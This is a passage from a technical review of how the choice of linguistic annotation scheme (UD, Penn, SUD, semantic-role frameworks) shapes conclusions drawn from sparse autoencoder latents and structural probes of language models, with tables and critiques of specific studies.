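where $T_c$ is the set of words tagged $c$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The core group is the smallest set of top latents whose coverage reaches 0.95. Coverage is a form of recall, so it takes no account of how often the latents fire on other words. The ranking does so only indirectly, since a latent that fires everywhere is unlikely to get a large positive weight.

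Together the 17 groups contain 498 different latents, 12% of which belong to more than one group. Bondielli and colleagues then trained a single classifier to choose among all 17 tags using only these 498 latents. The table shows the group sizes and the classifier's scores for nine of the tags.

| UD tag | Latents in the group | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCONJ (*and*, *or*) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
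| PART (particles) | 8 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| ADP | 16 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| SCONJ | 17 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| AUX | 28 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| NOUN | 34 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| INTJ (interjections) | 38 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| VERB | 52 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| ADJ | 81 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The classifier's overall accuracy in cross-validation was 0.87, close to that of a classifier that used every latent. It fell to 0.69 when the researchers replaced half of the 498 latents with random ones, and to 0.24 when they replaced all of them. The ranking therefore found latents that carry information about UD's tags, but the same procedure would presumably find compact groups for Penn tags too.

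Group sizes also depend on the layer. The adposition group has 71 latents at layer 2, 35 at layer 15 and 16 at layer 30, while the group for subordinating conjunctions has 7, 51 and 17 at the same layers. The total barely changes, at 530, 501 and 498. A count such as 16 latents for adpositions is therefore specific to one layer and one dictionary, as well as one tagset.

Closed classes, which rarely gain new members, mostly have smaller groups of latents than open classes such as nouns and adjectives. Bondielli and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that the model represents closed classes more abstractly. Four latents could cover the coordinating conjunctions by responding to one or two words each, without any of them responding to coordination in general.

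### Word forms and context

To provide baselines for the SAE's accuracy, the researchers trained probes on other representations of the same words and one probe on random labels. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the 17 tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones.

| Probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Dense activations, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
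| Input embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE latents, random labels | 0.54 | 0.42 |

(The running text of the paper gives the SAE probe's macro F1 as 0.97, but its table has 0.78. Only 0.78 fits the stated gap of 34 to 37 points between the real and random labels, because 0.97 would put the gap in macro F1 at 55 points.)

In the random-label control, each word form had the same arbitrary tag throughout the corpus. A probe that only memorised each word's tag should do as well on these labels as on the real ones. The actual probe did much worse on the arbitrary labels, so the paper concludes that "lexical identity plays a minor role".

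The result for the input embeddings makes that conclusion hard to accept. An input embedding is the vector the model looks up for a token before it processes any context. *Before* has the same embedding in every sentence, so a probe on embeddings has to give it the same tag every time. That probe still matched the SAE probe on both measures. A word's form is therefore enough for an accuracy of 0.88, and the probe used only the first piece of words the tokenizer splits.

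The random labels did badly because they scatter similar words across different tags, so the probe has to learn each word separately. Words with the same real tag tend to have similar embeddings, so a probe that has learned that *dog* and *cat* are nouns will probably get *hamster* right as well. The control rules out rote memorisation and shows that the latents group words in roughly the way UD does, but it doesn't show that they respond to how a word is used in a particular sentence.

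Although the two probes score the same, they may make different mistakes. The SAE latents might do better on ambiguous words and worse on rare ones. The SAE probe also seems to have needed far fewer inputs. The paper mentions a factor of about eight, which fits 498 latents against 4,096 dimensions. But the dense activations at layer 30 reached 0.92, with a third fewer errors than the embeddings, and the SAE probe shows no such gain. Accuracy on words that can take more than one tag, such as *have* and *before*, would be more informative than the overall figures.

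The choice of tagset affects which words need context to be tagged correctly. UD tags *chased* as VERB in both *the dog chased the cat* and *the dog has chased the cat*, so the form alone is enough. Penn tags it as a past tense (VBD) in the first sentence and a past participle (VBN) in the second, so a probe on embeddings must get one of them wrong. UD instead requires context for *has* and *before*, but the words that decide their tags usually come later, whereas the *has* that decides the tag of *chased* comes earlier. Penn tags might therefore reveal more of what the latents take from context, at least for verbs, and latents and embeddings might no longer tie.

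### Groups that fire on other words

On the held-out part of GUM, the right group fired on at least 92% of words for every tag except SYM (symbols) and X (a residual class). The groups also fired on many other words. Bondielli and colleagues measure this with a distinctiveness score,

$$D(c)=\frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'}M_{c,c'}}$$

where $M_{c,c'}$ is the share of words tagged $c$ on which the group for $c'$ fires. If all 17 groups fired equally often on every word, the score would be 1/17, or 0.06. The average over the tags was 0.27.

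According to the paper, a score of 1 means that a group fires only on words with its own tag. But the formula, as printed, adds up the groups that fire on words with a given tag. Dividing $M_{c,c}$ by $D(c)$ therefore gives the average number of groups that fire on a word tagged $c$, which is 2.8 for nouns and adpositions, 4.4 for subordinating conjunctions and 9.9 for interjections.

The researchers also wrote simple sentences around 160 nouns and 20 verbs, such as *There is a dog*, *I see the dog* and *I walk*, with optional adjectives, adverbs and punctuation. Average recall was 0.94 and average precision 0.19, so the right group almost always fired, along with about four wrong ones.

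Some of the false alarms come from latents that respond to the first word of a sentence, whatever it is. When the researchers put *1.* in front of the sentences, the latents that had fired on *I* fired on *1* instead. In a two-word sentence like *I walk*, half the words are first words, so the low precision probably exaggerates the problem. The same effect may inflate recall, since a latent that fires on *I* because of its position could count as a hit for the pronoun group.

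The paper's labels also seem to conflict with UD in these sentences. In discussing *I have a dog*, the paper treats *have* as an auxiliary, whereas UD tags it as a main verb. Recall for the shortest version of this template was 0.977, and *have* makes up at least a quarter of its words. If the scoring also labeled *have* as an auxiliary, the auxiliary group must have fired on at least 90% of these main verbs. This is expected, because the words that distinguish the two uses again come after *have*. But a researcher who followed UD would count these activations as errors, while the paper apparently counted them as successes.

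Bondielli and colleagues suggest that interjections in GUM overlap with other categories because annotation conventions assign words such as *like*, *well* and *God* to INTJ in some uses. They instead attribute the overlap of subordinating conjunctions with adpositions and verbs to shared word forms, such as *after* and *since*, and to regularities of position.

These two explanations are hard to separate. In both cases, one form takes several tags depending on its use, and the latents respond at least partly to the form. The boundary between ADP and SCONJ is also at least as much a matter of convention as the boundary of INTJ. Penn tags put both uses of *after* under IN, and some grammarians analyse it as a preposition in both. Penn also has an interjection tag, UH, which covers much the same words as INTJ. Switching to Penn tags would therefore remove most of the overlap between ADP and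 SCONJ, which the paper attributes to the words themselves, but leave most of the overlap of INTJ, which it attributes to annotation.

Position could also explain the figure of 9.9 groups per interjection. Interjections often open a sentence, and the researchers fed sentences to the model one at a time, so the first-word latents would fire on many of them. Comparing *well* and *oh* at the start and in the middle of sentences would separate the two explanations.

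A description can also group prepositions with conjunctions when no treebank is involved. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Partially Interpretable Features in Italian Small Language Models*, Bondielli, Passaro and Lenci used a language model to describe the latents of an Italian model in prose. One description, "Prepositions and conjunctions", resembles Penn's IN tag. But the examples quoted in that description, such as *di*, *in*, *da* and *nel*, are all prepositions or prepositions fused with an article. The latent may respond only to prepositions, and the describing model may have added the conjunctions.

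### What another tagset would change

Some of the GUM study's conclusions seem likely to hold under Penn tags. Adjectives have the largest group in the table, with 81 latents, and Penn divides them only into plain, comparative and superlative forms. Most adjectives are plain, so switching to Penn tags would still leave a large class without a latent of its own. The finding that closed classes have compact groups should also hold, since it mostly reflects how few forms they contain.

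The case is less clear for verbs. Penn divides them into six tags by form, and some of the 52 verb latents could correspond to one Penn tag each. Those latents would then represent several categories that UD merges, not one category spread over many latents. The class PART poses the opposite problem. In English, it consists mainly of the infinitive marker *to*, the negation *not* and the possessive *'s*, which have three different tags in Penn. A single latent covering all three would be odd, so the lack of one for PART is weak evidence about how the model handles grammar.

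The summary figures would also change under Penn tags. Latents shared by ADP and SCONJ count towards the 12% that belong to more than one group, but many of them would no longer count. The chance level for distinctiveness depends on the number of tags, so 0.27 can't be compared directly with a score from a tagset of a different size.

In their conclusion, Bondielli and colleagues recommend evaluating claims about latents against "theoretically grounded category inventories" rather than top-activating examples alone. This is good advice, because a full inventory forces the analyst to count misses and false alarms. But linguists have several such inventories, and UD's tags are a compromise designed to work across languages. The paper calls its labels "independently annotated". The annotators did not consult the model, but their labels still depend on a theory of word classes, and the paper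 does not list the choice of tagset among its limitations.

No published study appears to have scored the same latents under two annotation schemes. The materials for one exist, since Bondielli and colleagues have released their token-level activations and GUM gives every word a Penn-style tag as well as a UD tag. (A later section describes how such a test could work.)

At least one SAE study did choose Penn tags, for a different purpose. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, wanted to compare designs of the matryoshka SAE, in which nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activations on their own. The smallest part should learn the most general concepts, and they considered parts of speech a good example. They took seven tags from the Penn Treebank:

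- TO (the word *to*)
- IN (prepositions and subordinating conjunctions)
- DT (determiners)
- CC (coordinating conjunctions)
- NNS (plural common nouns)
- PRP (personal pronouns)
- POS (the possessive ending)

For each tag, they looked for the single latent in the model Gemma-2-2b that best identified it. They used the activations on each word's last token, whereas Bondielli and colleagues used those on the first.

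This selection suits a search for single latents because TO, CC and POS cover only a few forms each, and the set leaves out adjectives, verbs and singular nouns. A latent for *'s* could score almost perfectly on POS but would have low recall on UD's PART. The benchmark may therefore give higher scores to SAEs with a separate latent for each common function word, while a benchmark based on UD tags would give higher scores to SAEs whose latents group such words together. This means the tagset could affect which SAE researchers choose.

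Chanin and colleagues argue that when a dictionary is too small to give two correlated properties separate latents, training tends to mix some of one property into the latent for the other, which they call hedging. They found less hedging in larger dictionaries, but some remained even with 65,536 latents. This complicates comparisons with any tagset, because a latent that fires on both prepositions and conjunctions might be a product of the SAE rather than a category of the model.

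A related problem, absorption, has the opposite effect. A general latent stops firing on certain cases because a more specific latent fires on them instead. For example, a preposition latent might not fire on *of* if *of* has its own latent. Its recall would then be low under both UD and Penn tags, even if every label were correct. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude more generally that an inactive latent doesn't show that the information is absent.

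### One set of labels for 23 languages

UD uses the same names for grammatical features in every language, so researchers can test whether a model has one latent for plural or a separate one for each language. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested this in two models in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. Llama-3-8B was trained mostly on English data, while Aya-23-8B was trained for the 23 languages in the study. The SAEs were trained on 250 million tokens of mainly English text.

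The researchers trained a probe for each combination of language and grammatical feature value, such as plural number in German. They kept only features annotated in the UD treebanks of at least six of the languages. Each probe's input was the sum of the middle-layer activations of all tokens in a sentence.

Brinkmann and colleagues used attribution patching to find the latents behind a probe's decision. This method estimates how much the probe's output would change if a latent took the value it has on a different input. It multiplies the difference between the two values by the slope of the output with respect to that latent, which avoids running the model separately for every latent. They used a more accurate variant that adds up slopes at ten points between the two inputs, and kept the 32 most influential latents for each probe.

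The overlap between languages, measured as the number of shared latents divided by the number in either set, reached 50% for some features. At that level, two languages share about 21 of their 32 latents each. One latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that inflect for it. Different properties overlapped less, averaging 13.9%. Masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6%, which the researchers attribute to the many word forms that express both.

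They then tested the probes again after removing the latents that appeared in the top 32 for at least two languages. The average performance of the Llama probes fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it almost as much, to 64%. The probes thus depended heavily on latents that several languages share.

A further experiment tested whether the latents also affect the model's output. Llama-3-8B translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while the researchers held one latent, chosen by hand for each grammatical property, at a multiple of its highest observed value. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation as intended, and rarely changed the other properties. For some properties one latent was not enough, and some interventions produced degenerate text.

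The researchers picked latents that influenced probes trained on UD labels, then used the same probes to check whether a translation had changed. The test is not circular, because they ran the probes on the finished translation in a fresh run without the intervention, so the text itself had to be different. The paper also prints translations with visible word changes. The success rates still measure changes in the properties as UD defines them.

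UD's use of the same label names across languages cannot by itself make latents overlap, because the SAEs learned without labels and each language had its own probes. If the model handled German and Arabic plurals separately, the two plural probes should have relied on different latents. The overlap is therefore evidence about the model, and would probably remain if the labels were renamed.

UD determined what the researchers could compare. The six-language minimum excludes features that only a few languages have, which are the most likely to have language-specific latents. Annotation practice also limits the comparison, because a language can inflect for a property that its treebank does not mark. A study that started from each language's own grammatical tradition might find a larger share of language-specific latents in the same model.

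UD also gives the same label to categories that are only partly alike across languages. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that the same noun often has different genders in different languages, and that languages have different numbers of cases. A latent that responds to mentions of men would help a probe for masculine gender in every language, even though it is unrelated to the gender of the word for "table". High overlap for "masculine" could come from such a latent, from a latent for grammatical agreement, or from both.

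Sentence length is also a possible confound. Longer sentences are more likely to contain a plural in any language, and summed activations tend to grow with length, so a latent that fires on most words could help plural probes in every language. The low average overlap between different properties suggests this is not the main explanation, but comparing sentences of equal length would be a better check.

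The researchers advise caution in applying human concepts to language models. They also expect that in models trained mostly on English, the shared concepts will be biased towards how English handles them.

### Tense labels made by software

UD's features describe single words, which limits what a search based on them can find. French *aboiera* ("will bark") has a future-tense label because its ending marks the future, but neither word in English *will bark* has one. A search that relied on UD's tense labels could find a latent for the future in French but would have no English examples labeled as future to test it on.

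Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025), in *TenseLoC*, avoided this by making their own labels. They extracted simple clauses from UD treebanks in eight languages and used software to rewrite each one in the past, present and future. For example, *we lack sufficient information* became *we lacked* and *we will lack*. *Will lack* has the same label as a Spanish verb with a future ending. This gave them 18,580 training examples and 4,646 test examples. The labels contain few of the kind of mistakes annotators make, but some sentences are unnatural, and the researchers acknowledge that the rules for Hindi and Thai added some noise.

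They analysed Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of SAEs, an existing one called LLaMA Scope and their own, trained on Wikipedia in seven languages. In both, future forms clustered separately, while past and present were harder to tell apart. This might mean that the model represents the future more distinctly than the other tenses. In the English data, however, "future" just means "comes after *will*". The activations come from the main verb, so a latent for verbs that follow any modal would fit the label equally well. Sentences with *can lack* or *must lack* would be the obvious hard negatives, but the three-way scheme has no label for them.

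Tumurchuluun and colleagues selected tense latents by combining two rankings. The first ranked latents by how close their directions were to the model's vectors for tokens such as *did*, *does* and *will*, and the second used the weights of probes trained on the tense labels. They then narrowed down the candidates with a search on a small set of practice prompts. The first ranking is a useful safeguard because it does not depend on the tense labels, but it favours latents tied to particular words.

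In the final test, a multiple-choice task, the model had to choose the right verb form for sentences such as *Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman*. The researchers multiplied the activations of the selected English latents by a constant while the model answered. The table compares accuracy with their own SAE in place but no scaling to the best accuracy among the settings that amplified the latents. Because they chose the best of six settings on the test set, the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

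| Language and tense | No scaling | Best amplified setting |
|---|---|---|
| English past | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| English present | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| English future | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| German past | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| German present | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| German future | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The researchers conclude that the English latents transfer to German for the past and present but not the future. They suspect German word order is responsible, since the infinitive after *wird* ("will") goes to the end of the clause. A latent tied to *will* or to its usual position would produce the same pattern.

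The German present-tense result is also less clear than it looks. At layer 16, doubling the activations of the present-tense latents raised accuracy from 0.61 to 0.71, but cutting them to a tenth raised it to 0.72. If these latents encoded the present tense in German, weakening them should have made the model worse at choosing present-tense verbs.

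## Controlled comparisons: one model, several annotation schemes

Researchers have compared annotation schemes using probes on dense activations, but not yet on the same SAE latents. They keep the language model and the text fixed, change the annotation, and train a new probe for each scheme. The choice of scheme affects how well the model seems to represent grammar, and in which layers. It is harder to say which scheme is closer to the model's own organisation, because schemes also differ in tree shape and number of labels, both of which affect probe results.

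### How a structural probe recovers a tree

Kulmizev and colleagues carried out the first controlled comparison for syntax. They used the structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. It consists of two matrices, $B$ and $C$, which researchers fit to a treebank while the language model stays unchanged:

$$\|B(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)\|^2 \approx d_T(i,j), \qquad \|C\,\mathbf{h}_i\|^2 \approx \text{depth}_T(i)$$

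Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the activation vector for word $i$, $d_T(i,j)$ is the number of links between words $i$ and $j$ in the gold tree, and $\text{depth}_T(i)$ is the number of links between word $i$ and the root. The distance probe, $B$, estimates which words are neighbours in the tree, and the depth probe, $C$, estimates which of two neighbours is the head.

In UD, *dog* and *has* from the earlier example sentence are each one link from *chased* and two links from each other. The squared distances should therefore be 1, 1 and 2, which puts the three words at the corners of a right-angled triangle with the right angle at *chased*. In SUD, the right angle is at *has*. Because each scheme gets its own matrices, both probes could in principle succeed on the same activations.

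To build a tree, Kulmizev and colleagues made the word with the smallest predicted depth the root and allowed links only from a word with a smaller predicted depth to one with a larger. Links between words with a shorter predicted distance scored higher. They used the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm to find the tree with the highest total score, then computed its UAS against the gold tree.

### UD and SUD in 13 languages

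The researchers tested multilingual BERT, a 12-layer transformer, and ELMo, an older recurrent language model, with a separate ELMo for each language. They used UD treebanks and automatic conversions of them to SUD.

The probes worked best on layers 7 and 8 of BERT, where they reached a UAS of about 79 in some languages. Probes on ELMo never exceeded 65. Averaged over languages, the probes scored higher on UD from layer 3 of BERT onwards, by 3 points at layer 7 and by 4 points when they used a learned weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese the gap was 10 points or more in the best layers.

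For Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, the scores instead favoured SUD, mainly in the first four and last two layers of BERT. The difference shrank or almost disappeared in layers 7 and 8. One passage in the paper seems to give Turkish a UAS of 52 for UD and 43 for SUD, which is hard to reconcile with this description. The table shows the paper's overall conclusion for eight of the languages.

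| Language | Adpositions | Auxiliaries | Average tree height, UD | Average tree height, SUD | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25% | 14% | 4.40 | 8.18 | UD |
| Hindi | 22% | 9% | 4.25 | 7.41 | UD |
| Italian | 14% | 5% | 4.21 | 6.28 | UD |
| Chinese | 5% | 3% | 4.30 | 6.56 | UD |
| Finnish | 2% | 7% | 3.42 | 4.22 | unclear |
| Turkish | 3% | 2% | 3.01 | 3.37 | unclear |
| Korean | 2% | 0% | 3.86 | 4.07 | unclear |
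| Basque | 2% | 13% | 3.49 | 4.18 | SUD |

Differences in treebank size do not explain the result. When Kulmizev and colleagues cut every treebank to 3,664 sentences, the size of the smallest, the gap between UD and SUD barely changed.

They also checked whether SUD trees are simply harder to learn, by training full parsers on top of BERT. Average UAS was 89.9 for UD and 89.6 for SUD, while average LAS was 86.5 for UD and 86.8 for SUD, and neither difference was statistically significant. This shows that a more powerful system can learn either scheme from the same starting point. It doesn't show that BERT's original activations represent both kinds of tree equally clearly, because training the parsers also adjusts BERT's weights.

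### Why the probe did better on UD

One explanation is that the models organise sentences around links between content words, as UD does. Another is that structural probes handle shallow trees better, regardless of the theory of grammar they are based on.

Kulmizev and colleagues found some support for the content-word explanation when they broke the errors down by part of speech. A parser has to decide whether *from the room* belongs with *chased` or with *cat*. SUD records that decision in the head of *from*, and UD in the head of *room*. If the decision were equally hard in both schemes, accuracy would be lower for prepositions in SUD and for nouns in UD. Prepositions did have lower accuracy in SUD, but nouns had no corresponding drop in UD.

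The results for determiners suggest that tree shape contributes to UD's advantage. Both schemes attach *the* to its noun, so the content-word explanation predicts no difference, yet determiners were among the words for which UD had the largest advantage. Their depth in the tree does differ between the schemes. The last *the* in the example sentence is two links below the root in UD and four in SUD.

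Across the 13 languages, the average increase in tree height from UD to SUD correlated at 0.82 with UD's UAS advantage. The researchers conclude that lower tree height largely explains the preference for UD. Differences in the average distance between a word and its head did not correlate significantly with the UAS gap.

The correlation of 0.82 alone cannot show which explanation is right, because trees grow taller in SUD precisely when function words become heads. In the paper's treebank statistics, the share of adpositions correlates at about 0.9 with the increase in height, so under either explanation the probe should do better on UD for languages with many adpositions. Chinese is an exception because it has few adpositions but a large increase in height, and the probe clearly did better on UD. This fits the tree-height explanation, though it is only one language.

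In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect of depth within a single scheme. They trained structural probes on English UD trees, using activations from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Accuracy was lower for links that were longer or deeper in the tree. At depth 10, the probe did no better than an untrained baseline that measured distances between the raw activations. Word predictability had little effect on accuracy.

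Word distance had an even stronger effect than depth. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences such as *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*, the probe did better on the innermost subject and verb, which are deepest in the tree but next to each other. In sentences like *The keys to the cabinet are big*, it tended to mistakenly link *are* to *cabinet* as well as to *keys*.

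Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that probes may learn a bias towards nearby words, since most links in their training data are short. Probes' difficulty with deep structure could also arise because the models encode syntax in a way that no linear probe can read properly, or because the models themselves represent deep structure poorly. Whatever its cause, this difficulty would put SUD at a disadvantage even if the models had nothing like UD's preference for content words.

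Tree shape seems to explain most of the UD advantage, and the results don't show that BERT or ELMo "uses" UD. An artificial scheme could test this better. For example, researchers could attach both *from* and *room* directly to *chased*, which keeps the tree shallow but removes UD's link between the noun and its preposition. If probes recovered these trees as accurately as UD trees, height would probably explain the UD advantage.

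### Semantic roles under three schemes

Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, made a similar comparison for semantic roles, which record who did what to whom. They used three schemes:

- PropBank numbers the roles of each verb. Arg0 is usually the participant who acts and Arg1 the one affected.
- VerbNet has about 30 general roles, such as Agent and Theme, which verbs share.
- FrameNet groups words by the situation they describe and gives each situation its own roles.

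In *Mary bought a car*, Mary is Arg0, Agent or Buyer, depending on the scheme, and the car is Arg1, Theme or Goods. All three schemes were applied to the same 11,300 English sentences and the same 2,800 German sentences, so differences in text cannot explain differences between schemes within a language.

The probe received the activations of a verb and of one of its arguments, from multilingual BERT, and predicted the role. Instead of choosing one layer, it learned a weighted average:

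$$\bar{\mathbf{e}}_i=\gamma\sum_{l}s_l\,\mathbf{e}_i^{(l)}, \qquad s_l=\frac{e^{a_l}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i^{(l)}$ is the activation vector of word $i$ at layer $l$, $\gamma$ is a learned scale and the $a_l$ are learned numbers. The mixing weights $s_l$ are positive and add up to 1. A large weight means the probe relied heavily on that layer. The probe had separate mixing weights for verbs and arguments, so the researchers could see whether it used different layers for each.

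To interpret the weights, Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained further probes on simpler "anchor tasks", such as identifying the word itself, its dictionary form, its part of speech or its dependency relation. They treated each set of mixing weights as a probability distribution over layers and used Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the distributions differed. If a role probe and a word-identity probe have similar weights, they probably draw on similar layers.

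For arguments, the probes for all three role schemes relied on much the same layers as the dependency-relation probe. For verbs, the English PropBank probe again relied on those layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on lower layers, where probes find information about individual words. The VerbNet probe also used some of the layers associated with syntax. A researcher who used only PropBank would conclude that BERT handles the verb's part in semantic roles mainly in its syntactic layers, while one who used only FrameNet would place it in lower layers.

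### Labels that contain the verb

Part of this difference comes from the task. A probe has to identify the verb to distinguish Buyer from the roles of some other situation, but it can often distinguish Arg0 from Arg1 just by identifying which argument is the subject. The English data had 5 PropBank labels, 23 VerbNet labels and 189 FrameNet labels, so the comparison changes the number of labels as well as the theory of roles.

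The number of labels alone seems unlikely to explain the result. German PropBank has only 10 labels, compared with 29 for VerbNet and 300 for FrameNet, yet its verb probe behaved like the other two.

The history of the German labels offers a better explanation. Kuznetsov (2021) explains in *The Role of Linguistics in Probing Task Design* that the German corpus originally had FrameNet-style annotation, which an earlier project converted semi-automatically to PropBank's numbers. The conversion kept the numbers consistent within each FrameNet situation. The German verbs for *welcome*, *criticise* and *regret* belonged to the same situation, so their objects are all Arg3, while the object of the verb for *defend* is Arg1. Kuznetsov infers that this hidden grouping led the probe to use information about the verb. Two corpora can thus use the same label names for categories that work differently.

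The German corpus is smaller, which complicates the check. When Kuznetsov trained the English probes on fewer sentences, their mixing weights became more even across layers. An even spread can therefore result from too little training data rather than from the model distributing the information over many layers. PropBank accuracy levelled off after 1,000 to 2,000 sentences, while VerbNet and FrameNet accuracy kept improving.

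Accuracy is also hard to compare between schemes with different numbers of labels. Kuznetsov added a baseline that ran the probe on a BERT with randomised weights, which still gives each word piece its own fixed vector. The table shows accuracy on English for the trained and randomised models.

| Scheme | Labels | Trained BERT | Randomised BERT | Gain | Share of baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
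| PropBank | 5 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 88% |
| VerbNet | 23 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 89% |
| FrameNet | 189 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 90% |

PropBank has the highest raw accuracy, but FrameNet has by far the largest gain over the baseline. The three schemes are almost equal in the last column. A claim that a model "encodes PropBank better than FrameNet" would therefore depend on which column the researcher reported.

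A direct test of the confound would be to split PropBank's five labels by arbitrary groups of verbs until there were as many labels as in FrameNet. If the probe then moved to the lower layers, the need to identify the verb would be enough to explain the shift, without FrameNet's theory of meaning.

The kind of probe also matters. Kuznetsov found that mixing weights for dependency relations looked similar across schemes and datasets, including four English UD treebanks of different sizes and genres. Structural probes did detect a difference between UD and SUD. Agreement between schemes on one probe is thus weak evidence that the choice of scheme doesn't matter. Kuznetsov recommends that researchers always state which formalism and implementation they used, and test more than one where they can.

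### Word distance and diversity in five models

A single score for a whole scheme can hide large differences between its relations. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy separately for each relation in BERT-base, DeBERTa-v3-base, ModernBERT-base, GPT-2-base and GPT-J-6B.

Their labels are 42 Stanford dependency relations, which a program derived from the phrase-structure trees of the Penn Treebank's newspaper text. Stanford dependencies make a preposition the head of its noun, as SUD does, but make an auxiliary a dependent of the main verb, as UD does. The results of this study and of the UD-based work by Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore concern different trees, even though both used structural probes on English.

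The researchers trained the distance probe without relation labels, then calculated the share of each relation's links that it recovered, ignoring direction. Accuracy was highest for relations such as fixed multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries, and lowest for relations that join clauses, such as the link between *burned* and *forgot* in *the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven*. Frequency did not explain the ranking, since some relations of similar frequency had very different scores.

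Two properties explained much more. One was the number of words between the head and its dependent. The other was the diversity of the words that serve as heads, which Vigneaux and colleagues measured with a version of entropy that counts similar words as partly the same:

$$H_{\text{head}}=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2\sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of the relation's links that have word $x$ as head, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity between words $x$ and $y$, from 0 to 1. A relation with two equally common heads has an entropy of 1 bit if their similarity is 0, and 0.15 bits if it is 0.8.

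For BERT-base, a regression across the 42 relations gave

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.045-0.082\,H_{\text{head}}-0.252\,\text{mean}(\log\delta)+0.163\,\text{sd}(\log\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the distance in words. If the logarithms are natural, as elsewhere in the paper, doubling every distance in a relation lowers its predicted accuracy by about 17 percentage points. One extra bit of head diversity lowers it by about 8. The equation accounts for 74% of the variation between relations, weighted by their frequency. In the other four models it accounts for 61% to 75%, and every coefficient has the same sign. The diversity of the dependents had no comparably significant effect.

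Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of diversity as a limit on abstraction. If a model represented "subject of" as a fully abstract relation, the diversity of heads should matter little. But head diversity and distance also depend on the annotation scheme. Moving the head from a noun to a preposition changes both without changing the model.

These findings seem to imply that SUD should be easier to recover than UD. Links in SUD are shorter on average, and its heads should be less diverse because many words have a function word as their head. But Kulmizev and colleagues found the reverse in most languages. Tree depth, which the regression leaves out, could explain the conflict. Kulmizev and colleagues also required the probe to get the direction of each link right. Running the regression on UD and SUD versions of the same text, with depth as an additional predictor, would help separate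 these effects.

As a control, Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the analysis on one of the RoBERTa models that Sinha and colleagues trained on shuffled text. The effect of distance vanished, which they take as evidence that the effect does not come from the treebank or the scoring method. But the probe recovered only 9.3% of links from this model, against 81.5% from BERT-base. A random tree over 20 words contains 10% of the correct links on average, so there was hardly any accuracy left for distance to reduce. The 9.3% is also surprisingly low, since Sinha and colleagues had much more success with a different kind of probe.

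### Comparisons with other formalisms

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the dependency schemes UD, SUD and Stanford Dependencies with constituency (phrase-structure) and categorial grammar on a single current language model, using the same text and probe.

The closest recent work, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), examines 13 models for signs of the Minimalist Program's phases, which UD leaves out. Following Kennedy's design, it keeps the UD distance between two words fixed and varies the size of the embedded clause. In all 13 models, the question word and the embedded subject were further apart in the probe's space when the embedded clause was finite than when it was an infinitive. This also held when the main verb stayed the same.

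UD tree distance therefore misses something that the probe can detect. That doesn't make phases the right description, since many theories distinguish finite clauses from infinitives. UD marks this distinction too, in its verb features, but it doesn't change tree distances. The result is better evidence against relying on tree distance alone than for Minimalism.

Other recent studies use different formalisms but do not hold the model constant. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) examines models that build their own syntactic structure, two using dependency graphs and one using constituency trees. The models also differ in architecture, so either factor could explain a difference in performance. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) supplements a dependency-based description of model outputs with combinatory categorial grammar, in which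 each word's category specifies what it can combine with. It accepts dependency grammar as a good first account of what models visibly do and does not treat the two formalisms as rivals.

More often, a study uses one scheme and doesn't test how it affects the results. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) found that BERT builds small phrases, such as subjects and objects, in lower layers than the skeleton of the clause, which they define as the root verb and its direct dependents. They used trees from the spaCy parser without human correction. If an auxiliary were the root, as in SUD, the skeleton would have different, often shorter links, and it might emerge in an earlier layer.

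*Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 160 studies and classifies them by linguistic level, phenomenon, language, model and method, among other things. Annotation scheme is not one of its categories, which suggests that researchers rarely treat it as a variable.

These formalisms could be compared fairly using the Penn Treebank's newspaper text, which already has phrase-structure, dependency and categorial analyses. The main difficulty would be choosing a common measure, because a structural probe is trained to predict distances between words, while much of the information in a categorial analysis is in the category of each word.

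### From dense probes to single latents

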